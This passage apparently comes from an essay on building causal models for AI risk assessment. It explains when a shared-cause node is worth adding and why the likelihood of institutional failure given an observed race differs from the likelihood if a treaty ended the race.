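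The two extra judgements needed to model a shared cause are therefore worth making when somebody can influence or at least observe the cause. A node for something nobody can change or observe, such as whether alignment is inherently difficult, may still help an assessor think, but it doesn't give a government any new options.

The wording of the questions also matters. The answer to "How likely is institutional failure if there is a race?" is what the assessor would expect on learning of a race, which does not necessarily show what would happen if a treaty ended it. Suppose mistrust between great powers causes both the race and the weakness of institutions. Learning of a race would then be a good reason to expect institutions to fail, but ending the race by treaty might leave them as weak as before. To compare policies, an assessor also has to estimate how likely institutions would be to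 fail if governments stopped the race and nothing else changed.
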